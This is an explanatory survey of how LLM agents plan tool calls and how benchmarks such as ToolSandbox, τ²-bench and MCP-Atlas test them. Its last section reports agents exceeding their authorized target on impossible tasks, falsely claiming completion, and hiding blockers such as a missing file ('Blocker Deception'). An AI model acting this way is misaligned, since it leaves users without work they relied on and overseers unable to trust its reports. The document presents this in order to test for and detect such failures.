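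These percentages may overstate the files' quality, because they count the problems that a planner could solve using the generated file, without checking whether the plans would work under the real rules. A file that omitted the phone's need for cellular service would make planning easier and would count as a success. By the study's other measure, the files did well in most domains, containing 97% to 99% of the true preconditions and effects on average. But even a few omissions can prevent a planner from solving many problems. In Barman, the hardest domain, GPT-5 mini's files lacked about eight of the 109 preconditions and effects, and a planner solved only a third of the problems.

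*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) did test plans against the real rules. Its agent writes both files from a short description, uses a planner and a syntax checker as tools, and revises the files until it accepts them. A simulator then runs the plan. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, the agent produced a working plan for 89.6% of 106 problems. Adapted versions of two earlier translation systems managed 45.3% and 34.9%. The same model managed 74.5% when it reasoned step by step and wrote the plan itself, so poor translation gave worse results than no translation.

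The simulator also exposed errors that a planner can't detect. The planner found plans for 104 of the 106 problems, but nine of these plans failed in the simulator because the generated files had the rules wrong. In one domain, a robot moves rings between pegs, and models often left out the rule that a ring can't move while another lies on top of it. A second model call, which compared the plan with the original description, detected many such errors. Without it, 28 plans failed instead of nine. The approach also depended heavily on the model. The share of working plans fell to 53% with gpt-oss-120b and to zero with Llama 4 Scout, though each model had only one run per problem.

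### Proposing a plan and checking it

The second approach, proposed in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), leaves the planning to the model and uses other programs to reject bad plans. The model contributes candidate plans and approximate knowledge of the subject. External checkers use a formal description of the actions to guarantee that any accepted plan is valid.

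Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. The checker applies the successor rule once per action and then compares the final state with the goal. If a proposed plan starts low-battery mode before sending the message, the checker can report that `send_message` needs `cellular_on` and that the earlier action deleted it. The model can then swap the two calls.

*Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives feedback of this kind. It uses a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, trained to write plans and correct them. The checker distinguishes between conditions that no action supplies, conditions that an action supplies too late, and conditions that another action removes before they are needed. On 480 problems from eight domains, 81.7% of the model's first plans were valid, rising to 90.8%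 after up to three rounds of correction.

The 2024 paper's claim that language models cannot plan by themselves is out of date. In the same test, Kimi-K2.5 wrote valid plans without a checker for 89% of the problems, and for 79% of those that needed more than about 80 actions. The argument for a checker still holds, because about one plan in ten failed, and an agent without a checker would discover the failure only partway through booking a real trip.

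A checker can't show that a request is impossible. After three rounds, the trained model still had no valid plan for 9% of the problems, although an ordinary planner had already solved all of them. The checker also needs the same formal description of the actions as a planner, and tool catalogues rarely contain one.

### Compiling the catalogue

Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning (CGAP), which Shrestha and colleagues published in October 2026, gets most of this description from the tool schemas. A fixed rule makes a tool's required inputs its preconditions and its outputs its add effects, and the language model never writes a planning action. This approach is close to older work on chaining services. The CGAP paper cites that work, including McIlraith and Son's Golog system, SHOP2 and SyPet, while the NaviAgent and GRAFT papers do not.

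The program matches inputs and outputs by name, so an output called `lat` supplies an input called `latitude` only if someone has listed the two names as equivalent. If a tool has no output schema, the program guesses its outputs, and at run time it treats a guessed output as available only if the tool's response contains it.

The planning state records Available(latitude) once a latitude has a source, which can be a phrase in the user's message or a field in a tool's response. It omits the value because the planner can't predict which coordinates `lookup_city` will return.

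For each request, CGAP works as follows:

1. A language model lists the results that the user wants and names the tool that delivers each one. It doesn't list any preparatory steps.
2. Each wanted result becomes a separate goal. A planner searches for the shortest sequence of tools that achieves all the goals, examining up to 2,048 states.
3. For the next tool in the plan, a model states where each argument comes from. An ordinary program copies the value from that source, converting it if necessary.
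4. Before the call runs, the program checks that its preconditions hold, that its arguments fit the schema and that the application allows it.
5. If the call was supposed to deliver a wanted result, another model call compares the response with the request. The goal counts as achieved only if the two match.

CGAP gives each wanted result its own goal fact, which only a new call can make true. This matters in long conversations because if the goal were just to have a forecast, yesterday's forecast in the conversation would satisfy it.

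Step 3 prevents the model from inventing a flight number, because every value must have a source. An application can also configure default values. For the question about a late flight to Lisbon, the search would run out of states to explore and report that no plan exists. Shrestha and colleagues prove that, in this case, no sequence of calls that passes the system's checks could complete the request. The proof applies only to the catalogue as compiled, so it doesn't cover a tool whose useful output nobody declared. If the search reaches its limit of 2,048 states first, a plan may still exist. With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, 11% of the turns ended in one of these two ways, but the paper doesn't report how many ended in each.

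### Five planned actions, seven calls

In Shrestha and colleagues' two-city weather request, the user wants forecasts for Paris and Nice next Monday, and for Nice on Tuesday. The language model lists these three forecasts as the wanted results, and the planner returns five actions: `lookup_city`, `resolve_date` and three calls to `forecast`. The plan includes only one city lookup because Available(latitude) doesn't specify a city, and only one date conversion for a similar reason.

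During execution, the program can't fill in the second forecast because this plan gives it only the coordinates of Paris. The model detects this and requests another lookup. The system lets it insert up to four supporting calls at a time, as long as the rest of the plan stays valid. The inserted calls can't add, remove or reorder the forecasts.

| Call | In the plan? | Source of the arguments |
|---|---|---|
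| 1. `lookup_city` | Yes | "Paris" in the request |
| 2. `resolve_date` | Yes | "next Monday" in the request |
| 3. `forecast` for Paris on Monday | Yes | Calls 1 and 2 |
| 4. `lookup_city` | Inserted | "Nice" in the request |
| 5. `forecast` for Nice on Monday | Yes | Calls 4 and 2 |
| 6. `resolve_date` | Inserted | "Tuesday" in the request |
| 7. `forecast` for Nice on Tuesday | Yes | Calls 4 and 6 |

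The planner therefore determines which kinds of call the request needs and their order, and the model determines how many times to make each supporting call. If the user then says "Use Wednesday instead of Tuesday", the system needs only two more calls, one for the date and one for the forecast, because the coordinates of Nice are still available.

The checks don't catch some of the model's errors. It could look up Paris twice, and the plan would still be valid. If it cited the coordinates of Paris for the forecast in Nice, the call would pass every check before it ran, because the latitude has a source and fits the schema. The comparison in step 5 should detect the mistake, but only after the call, which may be too late if a similar mistake books a hotel in the wrong city.

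### Results on four benchmarks

Shrestha and colleagues compared CGAP with a plain agent that called the same tools in a loop. They tested both on a simulated phone (ToolSandbox), multi-step travel requests (ComplexFuncBench), conversations that need several rounds of tool calls (BFCL multi-turn) and customer service for a shop (τ²-bench retail). Scores are out of 100.

| Model | Method | ToolSandbox | ComplexFuncBench | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench retail |
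|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Plain agent | 52.3 | 47.6 | 34.0 | 47.4 |
| | CGAP | 81.2 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Plain agent | 58.6 | 53.2 | 48.0 | 33.3 |
| | CGAP | 83.1 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 44.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | Plain agent | 72.4 | 60.8 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| | CGAP | 86.3 | 66.0 | 62.5 | 73.7 |

CGAP did better with every model on every benchmark, and none of these differences is likely to be due to chance. The largest came from ToolSandbox tasks in which a tool works only when the phone is in certain states. With gpt-oss-20b, the score on these tasks rose from 62.8 to 98.4.

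CGAP had an advantage on those tasks because its planner had rules about the phone that the plain agent lacked. Shrestha and colleagues therefore gave another agent the same rules as text, such as "Getting the current location requires location services." That agent scored 79.6, so knowing the rules accounts for about half of the improvement, and the rest comes from having software apply them.

CGAP used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens as the plain agent. On ToolSandbox, it averaged about 98,000 tokens per task, compared with 62,000 for the plain agent. The extra tokens alone don't explain the gain. When the plain agent used a similar number to check its own work, its scores on the four benchmarks rose by only 3 to 5 points. Adapted versions of ReWOO and LLMCompiler, which also plan before acting, scored well below CGAP, although other adaptations might do better. The paper doesn't measure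 how long CGAP takes.

### Which parts help

Shrestha and colleagues tested what the planner contributes by replacing it and keeping the rest of the system. In one version, a language model wrote the plan from the same list of actions, with one chance to repair an invalid plan. In another, a simple program traced each goal backward through the tools that supply its inputs and ignored delete effects. They also removed the rule that every argument needs a source and, separately, the final comparison with the request. The table gives the change in score with gpt-oss-20b.

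| Change to CGAP | ToolSandbox | State-dependent tasks only | ComplexFuncBench | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the plan | −16.8 | −27.7 | −4.4 | −10.0 | −7.9 |
| Dependency graph replaces search | −3.1 | −8.9 | −0.4 | +0.5 | −1.8 |
| Arguments need no source | −5.4 | −4.3 | −3.6 | −5.0 | −5.3 |
| No comparison with the request | −2.7 | −1.8 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −2.6 |

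The dependency graph kept nearly 90% or more of CGAP's advantage over the plain agent on all four benchmarks. Working backward from outputs to inputs is therefore enough for tools that only return data, as it was for the systems that chained Web services. Search was clearly better only on the state-dependent tasks, where one call can undo what another needs. Search is still a sensible default because examining 2,048 small states probably takes far less time than one language model turn.

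Much of CGAP's advantage doesn't depend on the planner. When gpt-oss-20b wrote the plans instead, the system still scored 64.4 on ToolSandbox, 12 points above the plain agent. The separate goals and the checks on each call presumably account for this gain.

### Stronger models and hand-written rules

The planner matters less when the language model is better. The next table shows CGAP's total gain over the plain agent and how much of that gain was lost when a language model wrote the plans.

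| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b: total gain | gpt-oss-20b: lost without the planner | GPT-5 mini: total gain | GPT-5 mini: lost without the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | 28.9 | 16.8 | 13.9 | 4.8 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 10.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| BFCL multi-turn | 18.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| τ²-bench retail | 14.0 | 7.9 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

With GPT-5 mini, only the ToolSandbox loss is large enough to rule out chance. One reason is that GPT-5 mini makes fewer planning mistakes than gpt-oss-20b. With gpt-oss-20b, 23% of turns ended because the plan was still invalid after the repair, compared with 4% with GPT-5 mini. Allowing more repairs would have narrowed the gap for the weaker model as well.

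The strongest model that Shrestha and colleagues tested was GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, so it is unknown how much CGAP would help a leading model of late 2026. The trend suggests that it would add little to the success rate on requests like these. But CGAP's guarantees don't depend on the model. A company might accept the extra tokens to have a record of where each argument came from, or to be sure that no call runs before its known preconditions hold.

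These guarantees depend on the accuracy of the planner's rules. A person wrote the rules for ToolSandbox, and the other three benchmarks had none. In the shop benchmark, a customer can cancel only a pending order, but the planner had no rule for this and the tool rejected the call. The evidence that search helps with delete effects therefore comes from one benchmark, ToolSandbox, which simulates a phone, and one model, gpt-oss-20b.

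The phone needed only a few rules, but a company with hundreds of tools would need many more. A language model could draft them, as in the domain-writing system of Liu, Kong and colleagues. But that system worked from text describing how each action changes the world, and many tool descriptions leave this out. A planner can't detect a missing rule, so a person who knows the tools would still have to review the draft.

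## Testing whether a composition is correct

Suppose a user asks an agent to move her hotel booking in Oslo from Friday to Saturday and tell her the new price. The agent calls `find_bookings` to get the booking number, `change_booking` to change the date and `get_price` to look up the price. It then replies that the booking is now for Saturday and costs €140. Any of these steps can go wrong, and no single test detects every kind of mistake. A *plan validator*, which checks a finished plan against formal descriptions of the actions, can detect some of these mistakes.

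| Question | Possible failure | Can a plan validator detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does every call have its inputs and preconditions? | The agent calls `change_booking` without a booking number | Yes, if the descriptions are complete |
| Are the arguments the right ones? | The user has two bookings in Oslo, and the agent moves the wrong one | Only if the goal identifies the right booking |
| Does the final state match the request? | The hotel's system records Sunday | No, because the validator only predicts the state |
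| Were there needless or harmful calls? | The agent cancels and rebooks, which loses a discount | Needless calls often, harmful ones only if a rule forbids them |
| Is the report to the user true? | The agent gives Friday's price | No |

Checking whether the arguments are correct is difficult because the agent often has to find the right booking number itself. A validator could check the number if the goal included it, but the user doesn't know it when she makes the request.

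A validator can look for unnecessary calls by removing each one in turn and checking whether the plan still works. This method misses some pairs of calls that could be removed together. For example, if a plan turns the phone's cellular service off and then on again before sending a message, removing either call alone may break the plan, although removing both would improve it.

A validator also never runs a service, and neither did the checker in the Web Service Challenge. Benchmarks for tool-calling agents do run the calls, often on simulated services so that a test can't change a real booking. They then compare part of the run with a correct answer.

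### Comparing calls with a reference

The simplest comparison is between the agent's call and the call it should have made. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) does this by parsing each call into a syntax tree and comparing the function's name and arguments with the reference, so differences in spacing don't matter. Because the functions don't have to run, the method can cover thousands of them. BFCL also tests whether a model refrains from calling anything when no function fits the request.

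For longer conversations, BFCL checks the state of a simulated system after each turn, according to *bfcl v3*, the documentation from EvalScope, a program that runs the benchmark. Some of these conversations leave out a parameter or function the task needs. In 2025, Patil and colleagues found that the best models excelled at single calls but still had trouble with memory and long tasks.

BFCL covers a narrower range of tools than its row count suggests. Afsar found that 68.8% of the rows in BFCL's raw data exactly repeated the function name and description of another row, compared with 0.4% for real MCP tools. Such repetition can be reasonable, since a benchmark may include several questions about one function.

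Matching gets harder when a task takes several calls, because there may be more than one correct route. Zhong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ComplexFuncBench*, wrote 1,000 travel requests for 43 functions from Booking.com, with an average of five calls each. Their program accepts a call in any of three cases:

- it is identical to the reference call;
- it returns the same response, as when one call states that there is one adult and the other relies on the default;
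- a language model judges that the two mean the same, such as "NY" and "New York".

The annotators left only one correct route by choosing the shortest and removing overlapping functions. They also edited the responses. For example, a search for New York might return separate location codes for downtown, the airports and the tourist sights, and they kept only one. These changes make scoring possible but remove many chances to pick the wrong entity, a common problem in real catalogues. An agent that takes a longer valid route may receive an error message for a call that would have worked. The 1,000 requests come from only 100 templates, each with ten sets of details, so a model that can't handle one template may fail ten times.

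### Comparing final states

A test that compares only the result lets the agent reach it by any sequence of steps. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's written policy.

In the shop and airline tasks, the agent passes if the database ends in the right state and the customer has received all the essential information, as *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains. For the hotel request, the database would have to show Saturday, and the agent would have to state the new price. A second booking would fail the test because it would leave an extra record in the database. But the test wouldn't detect a change the agent made and then reversed, even if the real hotel would have charged for it.

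In the phone company's tasks, the customer can also act, for instance by switching off airplane mode when the agent asks. A program builds these tasks by combining small problems, each with one function that creates the problem, one that solves it and one that tests whether the phone now works. The program also confirms that the complete solution passes the tests and that a partial one fails. This produces 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. Success depends only on the final tests, so an agent could pass even if it changed something they don't cover.

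One run per task doesn't show whether an agent is reliable. τ²-bench therefore reports *pass^k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* runs of the same task. Suppose one agent always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 75% chance of success on every task. Both score 75% on a single run, but over four runs the first still scores 75% and the second scores 0.75⁴, or 32%. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it handles well, but the second might fail on any task.

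In single runs, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 74% of the shop tasks but 34% of the phone company tasks. Its success rate on the phone company tasks was 18 percentage points higher when it controlled the customer's phone itself, so part of the difficulty was guiding another person.

The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people review conversations and found customer errors in 40% of the shop conversations and 47% of the airline ones. The errors made the task impossible in 12% of the shop conversations and 13% of the airline ones, so even a perfect agent would have failed those tasks. The rate was lower for the phone company, at 6%, because the customer's limited set of tools constrained what it could do.

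### Milestones and minefields

A final state also doesn't show how far a failed agent got. In ToolSandbox, the simulated phone described earlier, Lu and colleagues score the steps in between. Each of the 1,032 scenarios has *milestones*, events that must happen, some of them in a fixed order. If the user wants to send a message while cellular service is off, the milestones are:

1. Cellular service is on.
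2. The agent has searched the contacts with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent has called `send_message` with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains the right number and roughly the right text.

A program finds the best way to pair the milestones with events of the run, scores each pair from 0 to 1, and averages the scores. The agent can make extra calls or recover from errors without losing points.

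Some scenarios also have *minefields*, events that must not happen. In one, the agent needs the current time to calculate how far away a date is, but the catalogue has no tool that supplies it. Any call to the date calculator would therefore use an invented time, so it reduces the score for the whole run to zero.

Minefields can reward a model that fails to call tools. In the 2024 tests, the small model Mistral-7B scored 76.8 out of 100 on tasks with missing tools, while GPT-4o scored 42.0. Mistral-7B did well mainly because it often failed to call tools at all, and it scored only 9.5 on tasks that needed several calls. Testers should therefore read scores for restraint alongside scores for completing tasks.

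Writing milestones takes expert knowledge of the tools and many revisions, which limits how many scenarios a team can produce. The simulated user also made errors in about 8% of runs.

### Checking the answer on real MCP servers

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 36 real MCP servers instead of simulations. Each of its 1,000 tasks gives the agent 6 to 37 tools, of which it needs 2 to 8. The requests don't mention any tools, and 98.6% of the tasks need tools from more than one server.

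The score depends only on the final answer, so needless or harmful calls don't affect it. Experts list the facts that a correct answer must contain, on average 4.7 per task. A language model then gives 1 point for each fact that the answer contains, half a point for a partial match and 0 for a miss. A task passes if the average is at least 0.75. An answer with three correct hotel prices and one wrong one would therefore pass, even though the error would matter to a user who booked the fourth hotel.

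The scores below are for models available in spring 2026. The last three columns show the share of each model's failures that an automated system attributed mainly to each cause.

| Model | Tasks passed | Stopped early | Combined the results wrongly | Called no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 82.2% | 11.4% | 16.9% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% | 3.8% | 25.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.2% | 42.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% |
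| GLM-5.1 | 75.6% | 3.8% | 22.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.6% | 41.4% | 11.2% | 3.0% |
| o3 Pro | 44.5% | 17.2% | 4.5% | 40.1% |

Across the 20 models tested, 63.3% of failures came from misunderstanding the task, stopping too soon or misusing the results, and the other 36.7% came from the tool calls themselves. A benchmark that checks only the form of each call would miss most of these failures. The models also failed in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview often stopped before it had all the facts, while Claude Opus 4.7 usually kept going but was more likely to combine the facts wrongly.

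The order of the top models is uncertain. Bandi and colleagues repeated the scoring with three judge models, and each tested model's score varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points, while only four points separate the top three. Claude Opus 4.7 came second, third or fifth, depending on the judge. The main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was also one of the tested models. The servers are live, so their data can change after the experts write down the correct facts.

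Half the tasks are published with their answers. On average, OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on the public half than on the other half, Anthropic's 4.8 points and Google's 5.2. If the public tasks were just easier, the gaps should be more alike, so some models may have seen the answers in training. But the number of models is small, and Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

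For the other four benchmarks, the October 2026 scores from Shrestha and colleagues, given earlier, are more recent than those in the original papers, but they include no model newer than GPT-5 mini. The models tested on MCP-Atlas are also older than GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. Today's best agents probably score higher on all five benchmarks.

### How errors add up

Even a low error rate per call can make long compositions unreliable. If each call is right with probability *p*, errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, a composition of *n* calls succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 20 calls that are each right 98% of the time:

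0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

About a third of these compositions would fail. To succeed 95% of the time, the agent would need to get each call right 99.7% of the time.

Real agents sometimes complete more tasks than this formula predicts and sometimes fewer. In the 2025 results of Zhong and colleagues, GPT-4o got 80.55% of its calls right, and tasks averaged 5.07 calls. The formula predicts that it would complete about 33% of tasks, but it completed 60.5%.

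One likely reason is that errors cluster. Suppose an agent makes 100 wrong calls in 100 tasks of five calls each. If the errors fall at random, about 33 tasks will have no errors. If they all fall in the 40 hardest tasks, the other 60 will succeed. Errors tend to cluster because a wrong result can spoil the calls that use it, and an agent that gives up early misses several calls at once.

An agent can also succeed more often by fixing its mistakes. If the agent in the 20-call example noticed and fixed half of them, its effective accuracy per call would be 99%, and it would succeed 82% of the time instead of 67%. Some mistakes are harmless, such as a failed look-up whose result the answer doesn't need.

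Long tasks can also be harder than the formula predicts, because the error rate may rise as the conversation grows. *LongFuncEval* (2025) tests this with conversations of up to 80,000 tokens, in which a user might mention an office's location early on and ask for the weather there much later. It reports large drops in accuracy when models call functions with long inputs. In τ²-bench's phone tasks, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini almost never succeeded when a task needed more than seven actions, although those tasks also combined more problems. Newer models handle long tasks much better, but a developer still can't safely predict the success of a 20-call composition from a test of single calls.

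### Six failures and how they show

A tester who knows what each failure looks like can choose a check that will detect it.

| Failure | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Invented argument | The agent has no tool for the current time and makes one up | The value appears in neither the request nor an earlier result |
| Right type but wrong entity | A search returns several places, and the agent uses the first without asking | Every call succeeds, but the wrong record changes or the answer describes the wrong place |
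| Missing prerequisite | The agent sends a message while cellular service is off | The call usually returns an error |
| Repeated side effect | The agent books again after a timeout, although the first booking went through | The database contains two bookings, while the reply may mention only one |
| Stopping early | The user asks for prices at three hotels and gets two | The log lacks a call, and the answer lacks a fact |
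| Claiming completion | A file is missing, but the agent reports that the job is done | The reply reports success, but the log or the final state doesn't |

A missing prerequisite is usually the easiest of these to notice, but some capable models made this error more often than weaker ones. In the ToolSandbox tests, GPT-4 scored 69.2 on tasks that depended on the phone's state, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 82.6. Lu and colleagues traced the difference to parallel calls. GPT-4 would turn on cellular service and send a message at the same time, so the message could fail.

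A wrong entity is harder to detect because nothing returns an error. Checking for it requires a reference answer or a person who knows which record the user meant.

An agent that can't complete a task may also try something it has no permission to do. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Checking only the final answer could miss this behavior, so the test has to examine the agent's calls as well.

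False claims of completion remain a problem in current models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles blocking their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

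An omission of this kind can be worse for the user than the obstacle itself. If the agent reports that the hotel refused the change, the user can telephone the hotel, but if it reports only that the booking is in order, she may arrive on Saturday and find that she has no room. A test of the final state would show that the booking hadn't moved, but not that the agent had failed to report this. A program can detect the omission by comparing the reply with the log and flagging any claimed change without a matching successful call. The program first has to identify the claims in the reply, which is easier if the application requires the agent to list its completed changes in a fixed format.
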